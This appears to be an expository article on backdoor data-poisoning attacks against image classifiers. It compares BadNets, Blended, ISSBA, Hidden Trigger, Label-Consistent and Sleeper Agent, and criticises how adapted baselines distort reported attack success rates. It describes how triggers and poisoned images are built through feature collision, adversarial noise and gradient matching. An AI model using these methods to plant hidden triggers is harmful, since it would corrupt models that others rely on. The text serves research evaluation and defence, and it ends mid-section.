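# Comparing backdoor attacks fairly when baselines are moved to new networks and label rules

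## Backdoor attacks, threat models and the two usual scores

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that the model works normally until an input carries a secret signal, the trigger, and then gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. There the trigger may be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warp, and the attacker's answer is usually one class, the target class. The threat exists because most people who train classifiers rely on pictures, labels and pretrained networks downloaded from strangers, or on rented machines.

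Researchers have published backdoor attacks since 2017, and a paper that introduces a new one usually has a table comparing it with older ones. The older attacks are often adapted baselines, which means that other researchers have rebuilt them outside the setting their inventors had in mind, on a different network or under a different rule about labels. To interpret the numbers in such a table, readers need to know what an attacker may do and what the scores count.

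### A patch and a wrong label

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images and added a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies wrong labels and retrained an ordinary small network on the enlarged set. In one version, they labeled all stamped copies of one digit as one other digit, and they tried all 90 such pairs. The networks then classified stamped digits as the attacker intended at least 99.91% of the time. On unstamped digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, so a user who tests only on clean images would hardly notice the attack.

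This works because the network can lower its training error by relying on the trigger. If training pictures of ships, cats and trucks all bear the same patch and the label "bird", only the patch explains the label, so the network learns to treat it as evidence for "bird". *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) similarly argues that the network has to rely heavily on the trigger to tell the altered image from the original, because the two look alike but have different labels.

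In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) replaced the stamp with a transparent overlay. Their Blended attack mixes a pattern $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into a picture $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ and gives the result the target label. A small $\alpha$ keeps the pattern faint.

The range of attacks is much wider now. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys triggers made of reflections, geometric warps, ordinary sunglasses and energy hidden in chosen frequency bands, as well as triggers that differ from image to image. Some attackers edit the trained weights instead of the training data, in one line of work by flipping single bits in memory. Others target object detectors or segmentation models, where the aim may be to make an object disappear. *SoK*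 (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were still the most common test attacks.

### The poisoned training set and the two scores

Write the clean training set as $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. The attacker picks a set $S$ of these images, changes each one to $\tilde{x}_i$ and gives it a label $\tilde{y}_i$, which may or may not equal the old one. The victim trains on

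$$D_p = \{(x_i, y_i) : i \notin S\} \cup \{(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i) : i \in S\}.$$

If $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $y_t$ is the target class, then a simple patch attack has $\tilde{x}_i = T(x_i)$ and $\tilde{y}_i = y_t$. The poisoning rate is the altered share of all training images:

$$\rho = \frac{|S|}{N}.$$

Papers define this fraction differently, so two reported values may not be directly comparable. In the formula, and in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), poisoned images replace clean ones. Gu and Chen and their co-authors add poisoned images to the clean set instead. Someone who adds 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones may report 10% of the original set or 9.1% of the enlarged one. The difference is larger with *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which defines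 the rate for attacks that keep correct labels as a share of the target class alone. With ten classes of equal size, a rate of 0.5 under that definition is 5% of the whole set.

Two scores then describe the trained network $f$. Benign accuracy (BA) is its accuracy on test images without a trigger:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}.$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class:

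$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y_t,\ f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y_t\}|}.$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$, which some papers omit, follows *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It excludes images that already belong to the target class, because even a network with no backdoor would classify most stamped bird images as birds.

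Suppose a classifier has ten classes, "bird" is the target, and the attacker alters 100 of 10,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 1%. The test set holds 1,000 images, 100 from each class. Without triggers, the backdoored network classifies 920 of them correctly, so BA is 92%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that are not birds, and the network labels 810 of them "bird", so ASR is 810/900, or 90%. If the same network reaches 93% when trained on clean data, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The damage can't be judged from BA alone, because a weak network scores low with or without a backdoor.

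### What the attacker may know, control and want

Neither score means much without a threat model, a list of what a researcher assumes the attacker knows, controls and wants. These assumptions are best kept separate, because researchers vary them one at a time and changing any of them can change the scores.

- Control of labels. The attacker may be free to write any label, as in BadNets, or may have to leave labels alone and alter only pixels.
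- Number of images altered. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned pictures beside some 600,000 clean ones for an ASR above 90%. Li and colleagues set the poisoning rate at 10% for every attack they compared. *Poison in the Well* (2025) allows fewer than 25 images out of 50,000.
- Size of the change. Many attackers must respect a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel. A bound of 8/255 means that no pixel may move more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A BadNets stamp respects no such bound, since it simply overwrites the pixels beneath it.
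- Knowledge of the victim's network and data. The attacker may know the backbone (the network architecture, such as the older AlexNet or the now common ResNet-18), the training images, both or neither. An attacker who cannot see the victim model can prepare the poison on a surrogate model, a stand-in, and hope that the effect carries over.
- Training from scratch or fine-tuning. The victim may train all weights from a random start, or take a pretrained network and adjust it, sometimes only in its last layer. In the last-layer case an attacker who holds the same pretrained network already has nearly all the weights the victim will end up with.
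- Control of training itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *BackdoorBench*, separate attackers who can only poison data from attackers who also run the training, and who can therefore fit the trigger and the weights to each other.
- Goal. In a one-to-one attack the trigger redirects images of one source class to the target class; in an all-to-one attack it redirects images of every class. The "all-to-all" attack of Gu and colleagues is different again: it turns each digit into the next one up.

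Researchers commonly run BadNets, the oldest baseline in the field, as an attack that needs only poisoned data, and Wu and colleagues list it as one. Gu and colleagues, who introduced it, assumed a stronger attacker, a dishonest contractor who trains the network for the user. In some of their runs, they changed the step size and batch size until training converged, which someone who only supplies images could not do.

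### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Authors often use a colour to describe what the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network, and usually its training procedure and data. A black-box attacker does not know the network, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Definitions differ beyond that outline. The table compares those of Abad and colleagues with those in *Poison in the Well* and three other papers on attacks: *Sleeper Agent* (2021), *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) and *Diversity Matters* (2026). A dash means there is no definition of the term to compare.

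| Source | White-box attacker | Grey-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agent* | – | Knows the architecture, not the random starting weights | Does not know the architecture |
| *The Eminence in Shadow* | Knows the architecture and the data distribution | Knows the task and data domain, can guess the model family | Has no direct knowledge of task, model or data |
| *Poison in the Well* | Knows the architecture and part of the training data | – | Knows part of the training data; a separate "data-free" attacker knows neither |
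| *Diversity Matters* | – | – | Has the whole clean training set, knows nothing of the network or its training |
| Abad and colleagues | Has full access to network, weights, training and data | Anything in between | Has only indirect influence, for instance through stickers on street signs that may end up in training photographs |

Two columns of results headed "black-box" may describe attackers with very different powers, so readers have to check the assumptions behind each one. The attacker that *Sleeper Agent* calls grey-box would count as white-box in *The Eminence in Shadow*. The black-box attacker in *Diversity Matters*, who has every training image and can relabel some of them, would be grey-box to Abad and colleagues. Abbasi and colleagues use the same terms for what the *defender* can see.

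### Dirty labels, clean labels and the human check

Backdoor attacks also differ in how the poisoned training images are labelled. In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets or Blended, these images carry a wrong label, usually the target class. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image must look correctly labelled to a person, which is the test Turner and colleagues use.

They also showed why the distinction matters in practice. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 dirty-label poisons. The 300 images whose labels fitted worst according to the classifier included about 20 poisoned ones, plainly mislabelled, while a random 300 would on average have contained fewer than one. Someone could therefore have caught the attack by looking at a few hundred pictures. A dirty-label attack relies on nobody looking, which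 may be a reasonable assumption for a large collection scraped from the web but is a poor one for a smaller set that people have checked by hand.

Clean-label poisoned images pass that check, but they lose the mechanism that made BadNets work. When a picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the network can learn the label from the bird itself, so it learns little from a patch in the corner. The Label-Consistent attack of Turner and colleagues first distorts the bird slightly, making it harder to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger. The Hidden Trigger attack, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses poisoned images that show no trigger but produce nearly the same features inside the network as images that do. Other papers call the Label-Consistent attack LC or CLBD, and the Hidden Trigger attack HTBA or HTBD.

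Calling an attack "clean-label" is a judgement about how its images look, and authors have used the term loosely. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created several attacks that their inventors had called clean-label and found visible distortions in many of the images. One method, which had no fixed perturbation bound, made a cat unrecognisable. The label rule and the perturbation bound should therefore be considered together, because a large enough change to the pixels can leave an image that no longer matches its label.

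### Why authors rebuild older attacks

The easiest way to check whether a new attack beats the Label-Consistent and Hidden Trigger attacks is to copy the published ASRs into one table. To examine what such a table would contain, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created one original test of each attack as faithfully as they could. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured ASRs of 86% for Label-Consistent and 69% for Hidden Trigger.

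| | Label-Consistent | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Victim network | Narrow ResNet | Modified AlexNet |
| Training | From scratch | Fine-tuning of the last layer |
| Poisoned images | 500 | 800 |
| Trigger patch | 3 × 3 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Perturbation bound | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| ASR | 86% | 69% |

Only the bound is the same in both columns. The 17-point difference between the two scores may come from the attacks, the networks, the training, the patches or some mixture, and there is no way to tell which from the table. The papers differ even on assumptions that look easy to identify. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2018 version of the Label-Consistent attack and record it as tested only on black-box victims. The 2019 version generally assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure, and covers the weaker attacker in an appendix.

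Researchers therefore adapt the baseline. They fix one data set, one backbone and one threat model, then rerun every attack under those conditions, which often requires changing the older attack. Li and colleagues, whose own attack ISSBA hides a different invisible trigger in each image, gave BadNets a 20 × 20 patch because their images were far larger than MNIST digits. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) changes BadNets more, turning it into a clean-label attack "for a fair comparison". It tests this version against ResNet-18 on the standard backdoor data sets, adding a 5 × 5 trigger only to images of the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. All the attacks compared then follow the same label rule, but this version of BadNets lacks the wrong labels that the original depended on.

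Rerunning an attack also introduces choices that no threat model lists. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reran Sleeper Agent with no defence on the same victim architecture its inventors had used. The attack reached an ASR of 4.5% (± 4.3 points), which the paper calls an anomaly compared with the published result. It attributes the difference to the training hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the victim picks before training. A reader who saw only the rerun would think Sleeper Agent doesn't work.

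## A worked case: two clean-label attacks rebuilt on ResNet-18 and ImageNet

The appendix of the ISSBA paper compares ISSBA with two clean-label attacks. Li and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet-18 with ImageNet, dropped the rule that labels stay correct, and measured ASRs of 99.8% and 99.9%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported much lower ASRs: at most 69.3% for one, in tests with 20 classes, and 82.2% for the other. ISSBA itself reached 99.5%, which ranks it last of the three by ASR alone.

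### How ISSBA makes its triggers

BadNets and Blended put the same pattern on every poisoned image. Li and colleagues argue that defences catch such attacks mostly because of this repetition, since a defender can search for one thing that many images share. ISSBA gives each image its own trigger. The idea comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking data, and the design comes from StegaStamp, a system that hides links in photographs.

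The attacker first trains two networks together. An encoder takes a picture and a string of the attacker's choice and returns nearly the same picture with the string hidden in it. A decoder tries to read the string back. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

$$L = 2.0\,L_{\text{pixel}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{perceptual}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{code}}.$$

The first three terms keep the change hard to see. They measure the difference in pixels, the difference in the features of an image network (a rough proxy for what people notice), and how easily a separate critic network can detect the change. The last term counts errors in reading the string. The encoder fits the string to each picture's content, so the added noise differs from picture to picture.

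The attacker then passes some of the training images through the encoder and labels them as the target class. The victim trains the network as usual, and it learns to associate the hidden string with that class. To use the backdoor, the attacker encodes the string into a new image.

Li and colleagues tested how closely each trigger is tied to its image by adding to each test picture the trigger made for a different one. On ImageNet, ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, perhaps because faces are so similar. A picture's content seems to matter very little if the trigger was made for that picture. The ImageNet network assigned 1,000 encoded photographs from another collection and 1,000 encoded images of random noise all to the target class.

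The encoder took 7 hours and 35 minutes to train on ImageNet and then needed about 0.2 seconds per picture. An encoder trained on the faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, with an ASR of 99.4%, so an attacker could reuse an existing encoder.

### The main comparison, with BadNets and Blended

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes with 100,000 training images, each 224 × 224 pixels. They poisoned 10% of the images (10,000) and gave them all the same target label. They trained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and dropped tenfold after epoch 15 and again after epoch 20.

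The two baselines shared a trigger, a white 20 × 20 square with a cross-line in the bottom right corner. BadNets used it at full strength and Blended at 10%. This version of Blended is already a mild adaptation of the original attack by Chen and colleagues, whose cartoon overlay covered the whole picture.

| Training | BA (%) | ASR (%) | PSNR | Largest pixel change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
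| Clean data | 85.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
| BadNets | 85.9 | 99.7 | 25.6 | 235.6 |
| Blended | 85.1 | 95.8 | 45.8 | 23.4 |
| ISSBA | 85.5 | 99.5 | 27.2 | 83.2 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blended does better than ISSBA on both measures of visibility. They call ISSBA's trigger invisible because its encoder's noise blends into the image, while Blended's faint square still shows against a dark background. But ISSBA's changes are numerically large, moving a pixel by as much as 83 steps, about five times the limit in the Hidden Trigger attack.

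The scores without a defence are too close to show clearly which attack is stronger. Li and colleagues write that ISSBA reduces accuracy less than BadNets and Blended do on both data sets, but on ImageNet that is wrong for BadNets, whose BA was 0.1 points higher than that of clean training. They also repeated the comparison on VGG-16, an older and larger network, where BadNets scored 84.6% on clean test images and the cleanly trained network scored 83.9%. A backdoor is unlikely to make a network better at classifying clean images, so differences of 0.7 points in this set-up probably come from chance in training.

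ISSBA's advantage is supposed to appear when the network is defended. Li and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, a standard way of removing backdoors. The ASRs of BadNets and Blended fell sharply, Blended's to below 10%, while ISSBA's fell by less than five points. They also report that ISSBA resisted five other defences. These tests depend on the high ASR in the table, because a backdoor has to work before it can be shown to resist a defence.

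### The Hidden Trigger attack in its own setting

The first of the two attacks in the appendix is Hidden Trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) left the trigger patch out of the poisoned images so that the attacker could keep it secret until using it.

Saha and colleagues target victims who retrain only the last layer of a pretrained network. They used AlexNet, whose last layer (fc8) has as its only input the picture's features, which are 4,096 numbers from the layer beneath it (fc7). Two pictures with the same features are therefore classified the same way, however different they look to a person.

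Suppose the attacker wants dogs with a patch to pass as birds. The attacker takes a photograph $s$ of a dog and pastes the patch $p$ on it:

$$\tilde{s} = (1-m) \odot s + m \odot p,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker then takes a photograph $t$ of a bird and looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

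Here $f$ gives the fc7 features and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound, 16/255. The constraint keeps $z$ looking like the bird, so the label "bird" is correct. The objective pulls the features of $z$ towards those of the patched dog, so researchers call this a feature collision. When the victim retrains the last layer with $z$ in the training set, the layer learns to classify features of that kind as "bird". A new image of a dog with the patch has similar features, so the model classifies it as "bird" too.

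One patched dog would cover too small a region of the feature space, so the attacker optimises many poisoned bird images at once. At each step, the attacker draws new dog photographs, pastes the 30 × 30 patch at new random places, and pairs each patched dog with the poisoned image whose features are nearest. After many steps, the poisoned images spread over the range of features that patched dogs produce.

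All of this assumes that $f$ does not change after the attacker computes the collision. If the victim also retrains earlier layers, the features shift, and Saha and colleagues found the attack weaker in that case.

In a test with 20 ImageNet classes, the attack reached an ASR of 69.3% when the trigger was used only on images from a single source class. (Schwarzschild and colleagues also report 69% for this attack, but the match is a coincidence because they measured it on CIFAR-10.) When the trigger had to work on images from any class, ASR fell to 30.7%. Guessing among 20 classes would give 5%, so the backdoor worked, but unreliably. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 400 poisoned images, ASR was 36%.

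ISSBA's 99.5% should be compared with 30.7%, because both figures are for all-to-one attacks. The 69.3% figure is for a different attacker's goal, so using it would add another difference to those already in the comparison.

Saha and colleagues also ran BadNets in the same fine-tuning setting, using the same patch on images with wrong labels, and it scored about the same as their attack. In their released code, *Hidden-Trigger-Backdoor-Attacks*, switching to BadNets only requires changing the configuration so that the patched source images serve as the poison, in place of the images that imitate their features. The comparison suggests that the modest scores don't come mainly from the clean-label rule. Only the last layer was trained, so the network had little room to learn the patch in either case.

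### An attack built for video

The other attack comes from video recognition. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, began from the observation that backdoor attacks designed for pictures do much worse on video. They named four conditions under which such attacks are likely to fail:

- the input has more dimensions, as video does;
- the resolution is high;
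- there are many classes with few examples each;
- the poisoned examples must keep correct labels.

Their answer was a stronger trigger. BadNets uses an arbitrary patch and leaves it to the victim's network to learn what it means. Zhao and colleagues compute a patch that already pushes a network towards the target class. The attacker trains a clean model $g$ on the task, and then adjusts the patch $p$ to solve

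$$\min_{p} \sum_{(x,y):\, y \neq y_t} \ell\big(g(T_p(x)),\, y_t\big),$$

where $T_p$ pastes the patch on a video and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is small when $g$ answers $y_t$. The sum runs over videos from all the other classes, so the attacker gets one patch that works on most of them. The attack is helped by the fact that such a patch may fool a network that nobody has poisoned.

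Next, the attacker alters videos of the target class with an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the clean model worse at recognising them, and then adds the patch. The labels don't change, and the perturbation serves the same purpose as in the Label-Consistent attack.

Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of network. I3D processes a stack of frames together, while a CNN+LSTM runs an image network on each frame and passes the results to a second network that processes them in sequence. On UCF-101, a set of short clips of 101 types of human action, the attack reached an ASR of 82.2%.

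### What changed, and what the new scores were

Li and colleagues put both attacks on ResNet-18 and gave up the clean-label rule.

| | Hidden Trigger | Zhao and colleagues | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | AlexNet, last layer retrained | I3D and CNN+LSTM | ResNet-18 |
| Original data | ImageNet photographs | Video clips | ImageNet photographs |
| Original labels | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
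| Original ASR | 69.3% (one source class), 30.7% (any class) | 82.2% on UCF-101 | 99.5% |
| Network in the appendix | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Labels in the appendix | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| BA / ASR in the appendix | 84.4% / 99.8% | 85.5% / 99.9% | 85.5% / 99.5% |

For the Hidden Trigger attack, ASR rose by about 69 points from the original all-to-one test. Much of this rise must come from something other than the wrong labels, because Saha and colleagues tried wrong labels on their own network and gained little from them. Training the whole network is a likely cause, because its early layers can then learn to detect the patch. The number of poisoned images may be another, since Saha and colleagues used 400 in their largest test, while a 10% poisoning rate in Li and colleagues' set-up means 10,000. Readers can't separate these causes using the appendix alone, because they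 all changed together.

The move was even more favourable to the video attack. Zhao and colleagues listed four difficulties, and the adaptation removes two of them, since the inputs are now still images and the labels may be wrong. It eases a third because the ImageNet subset has about 500 training images per class, whereas UCF-101 has only around 13,000 clips across all its classes. Only the resolution stays roughly the same. An ASR of 99.9% here is compatible with the original finding that backdooring a video model under correct labels is hard.

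The differences among 99.5%, 99.8% and 99.9% hardly matter, and sampling error is only part of the reason. When Li and colleagues changed only ISSBA's target class, its ASR varied between 99.3% and 99.5%. All three attacks are also so close to the maximum of 100% that a strong attack and a slightly stronger one would have nearly the same ASR.

The one larger difference is in benign accuracy. The adapted Hidden Trigger attack ended at 84.4%, 1.4 points below clean training and 1.1 below ISSBA. The attack might have lowered accuracy, or the run might have been unlucky, given that BadNets scored 0.7 points above clean training on VGG-16.

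### Missing details of the adapted attacks

Li and colleagues omit several details needed to identify these two baselines. They don't give the poisoning rate for the adapted attacks. It was probably 10%, the rate they set for every attack in the main experiment. If so, a clean-label attacker could not have matched it, because the target class has only about 500 images to poison. They don't give the trigger size either. Saha and colleagues' patch was 30 × 30 pixels, more than twice the area of the 20 × 20 square in the main experiment. They also don't state how many times they trained each network.

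The most important omission is whether the adapted attacks kept their distinctive steps, which are the feature collision in the Hidden Trigger attack and the adversarial perturbation in the video attack. Both steps exist to get around the clean-label rule. The collision lets a correctly labelled bird image stand in for a patched dog image, and the perturbation weakens the genuine features of a correctly labelled video. An attacker who is allowed to label a patched dog image "bird" doesn't need either step.

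If Li and colleagues dropped the feature collision, their adapted attack pastes a patch at random places on images with wrong labels, which is close to BadNets with a movable patch. Nothing in the appendix confirms that they dropped it, so this is an inference, but the code of Saha and colleagues makes it plausible because it already includes this variant as a small change of settings. The scores also fit, with 99.8% for the adapted attack and 99.7% for BadNets, though almost any working dirty-label attack would score about as high.

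The same reasoning applies to the video attack. In Zhao and colleagues' code, one script computes the patch and another perturbs the videos, so someone could easily keep the first and leave out the second. The result would be BadNets with an optimised patch. It would still contain part of the original idea, whereas a Hidden Trigger attack without the collision retains only the patch and its random placement.

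Li and colleagues may instead have kept both steps and just allowed wrong labels as well. The baselines would then be odd hybrids that no attacker has much reason to build, but they would be closer to the originals. The published code doesn't show which they did. Its instructions cover ISSBA's own demonstration and training, and list the defence experiments as still to come.

### What the comparison was for

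In the appendix, Li and colleagues reported the BA and ASR of the two adapted clean-label attacks to show that the adaptations had worked, then used the adapted attacks to test a defence. They described both original works as outside the scope of their paper, which assumes an attacker who can change labels. The appendix wasn't meant to rank the three attacks, and it would be a poor ranking if read as one.

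The defence was SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed to catch inputs that hijack a network's prediction. It finds the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction and pastes them onto a set of harmless images. If a small region makes the network give the same prediction for many unrelated images, that region is probably a trigger.

Baselines with an ASR near 100% make sense for this purpose. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to the network's answer, can reveal a patch only if the network used it. If Li and colleagues had kept a Hidden Trigger attack that worked 30.7% of the time, the network would have assigned most triggered images to a class other than the target, and their maps would have shown little about the backdoor. The label rule also matters less here than it does for ASR, because SentiNet examines images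 at test time, when both attacks paste a visible patch on the input regardless of how the poisoned training images looked.

Li and colleagues made both baselines much stronger than they had been, and reported scores for them slightly above those of their own attack. There is no sign that they weakened the old attacks to make the new one look better, a common suspicion when baselines are adapted. Applying the clean-label rule to ISSBA would have put it at a much greater disadvantage. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tried this and found that ISSBA had only "minor effectiveness".

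The scores are misleading outside the appendix. A later author who copies "Hidden Trigger, ResNet-18, ImageNet: 99.8%" into a table of clean-label attacks would report a result that nobody obtained, because the 99.8% comes from an attack with wrong labels. It would be just as wrong to conclude that ISSBA is weaker than the attack of Saha and colleagues, or that their method works as well on a modern network as it did on the original one.

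Chou and colleagues built SentiNet to defend against attacks that are localised and universal, meaning that a single small region works on any image. A pasted patch fits that description, but ISSBA's noise covers the whole picture and changes with it. As expected, the saliency maps in the main experiment picked out the square of BadNets and Blended but not ISSBA's trigger. Li and colleagues also tested only the first half of the SentiNet procedure. Their example maps show which regions influenced the network's predictions in those pictures, but they give no detection rates, so readers can't tell how often SentiNet would have caught each attack.

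## Changing the network and the way it is trained

In the ISSBA appendix, the Hidden Trigger attack scored 99.8% on ResNet-18 with wrong labels. Other researchers measured 25%, 18%, 3.5% and 2% on ResNet-18 with correct labels. These lower scores differ partly because moving an attack to a new network can mean changing the architecture, the layers the victim trains, or the data. Researchers who adapt a baseline often change two or three of these together.

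### Why some attacks depend on a network

An attacker can stamp a patch on an image and give it a wrong label without using a network, so the same poisoned images can be used against any victim. Turner and colleagues reran BadNets on a ResNet with CIFAR-10, and about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a successful attack. The victim's architecture still matters somewhat, because some networks learn a patch less readily than others. In a 2023 evaluation of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models with dirty-label attacks on AlexNet, ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, and found that AlexNet was the most resistant.

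The Label-Consistent attacker does need a network. Turner and colleagues start with an image $x$ of the target class, say a bird, and a classifier $g$ that they have trained separately. They then search for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(x'),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ the classification loss. The result still looks like a bird, but $g$ has trouble recognising it. They stamp the trigger on it and keep the label "bird". They also tried blending the bird slightly towards another class with a generative network, which worked less well. With the noise, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the ten possible target classes. To check that the victim was relying on the trigger, they measured its loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed, and the loss stayed high throughout training.

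The attack carries over to a victim network other than $g$ if images that are hard for $g$ are also hard for the victim. Turner and colleagues tested an unfavourable case, in which $g$ was a VGG-style network trained on a different image collection and the victim was a ResNet. They chose VGG because noise that makes images hard for a VGG network tends to carry over poorly to ResNets, and vice versa. The attack was weaker but still worked.

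The Hidden Trigger attack depends much more on its surrogate, because its feature collision holds at one layer, with one set of weights. In AlexNet that layer is normally fc7, the second of three fully connected layers. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, which takes 512 features as input. Moving the attack means choosing a new layer and recomputing the poison, and the victim's features must still agree with those of the new surrogate.

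*Sleeper Agent* depends on a network in another way. Souri and colleagues wanted a hidden trigger that would still work when the victim trains a network from scratch. The attacker slightly changes some images of the target class without changing their labels. After training on them, the victim's network should give the target label to patched images from a source class. Optimizing the changes directly would require backpropagating through the victim's entire training run, so Souri and colleagues match gradients instead.

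A gradient gives the direction in which a training step changes the weights. Let $u$ be the average gradient on the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $v$ the gradient on patched source images with the target label. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images, within the perturbation bound, to minimise

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

When $\mathcal{A}$ is close to 0, the two gradients point the same way, so a training step on the harmless-looking images also moves the weights towards the backdoor.

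Souri and colleagues added two refinements. They poison the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and they retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while preparing the poison. Without the retraining, they would fit the poison to a clean network, although the victim's network learns from poisoned data. On ResNet-18, the two refinements together raised ASR from 33.95% to 85.27%. The gradients still have one entry per surrogate weight, so a victim with a different architecture may respond differently.

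| Attack | What the attacker computes on a surrogate | What has to carry over to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended | Nothing | Nothing |
| Label-Consistent | Noise that makes an image hard to classify | The image is hard for the victim too |
| Hidden Trigger | Images with the features of patched images | The features at the chosen layer |
| Sleeper Agent | Images with the right gradients | The direction of the gradients during training |

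### Changing one setting at a time

The most systematic evidence comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who started from the re-created tests described earlier and altered one component at a time.

Each score rests on 100 trials. In every trial, they drew one of ten trained networks, a random target image and a random class of images to poison, and checked whether the attack succeeded on that target image. Their success rate is therefore a share of trials, whereas ASR is usually a share of test images. With 100 trials, the standard error is

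$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/100},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. At 69%, this comes to 4.6 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

They also tested two triggerless attacks, which make a network misclassify one chosen picture without a patch at test time. Saha and colleagues based Hidden Trigger on the first, Feature Collision. The second, Convex Polytope, surrounds the features of the chosen picture with those of several poisoned images. A dash in the table means that the test was not run.

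| Success rate (%) | Label-Consistent | Hidden Trigger | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created baseline | 86 | 69 | 92 | 88 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80 | 18 | 4 | 88 |
| Victim unknown to the attacker | 86 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Augmentation, Adam optimiser | – | – | 42 | 37 |
| Augmentation, SGD optimiser | 1 | 11 | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on other data | 2 | 25 | 16 | 100 |

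Even the Hidden Trigger baseline was tested on a different network. Saha and colleagues had used a simplified AlexNet for CIFAR-10, while Schwarzschild and colleagues modified the larger ImageNet version to accept small images.

### ResNet-18 as the victim

On ResNet-18, Hidden Trigger's score fell by 51 points and Label-Consistent's by six. Label-Consistent's drop is barely larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about five points. These results fit how the attacks work, since Label-Consistent only needs images that are hard to classify, while Hidden Trigger needs matching features.

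Schwarzschild and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the Hidden Trigger poison on ResNet-18 for the 18% result. They probably did, because in their test with an unknown victim, poison made on AlexNet succeeded against ResNet-18 in only 2% of trials. If they did recompute it, the attack works much less well on ResNet-18 than on AlexNet even when the attacker knows which network the victim uses.

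The 18% doesn't prove that feature-based attacks are inherently weak on ResNet-18. Convex Polytope scored 88% there, in the setting its inventors chose and with a larger perturbation bound. Schwarzschild and colleagues moved Hidden Trigger to ResNet-18 with its baseline settings, which suited AlexNet. Searching for better settings might have raised its score, but their results don't show by how much.

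For Label-Consistent, the score against an unknown victim is the baseline score repeated, because the baseline already used poison made on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (one trained to withstand small perturbations) against a narrow ResNet. The two architectures are related, so the 86% is weaker evidence of transfer than Turner and colleagues' test with VGG.

### Augmentation and the optimiser

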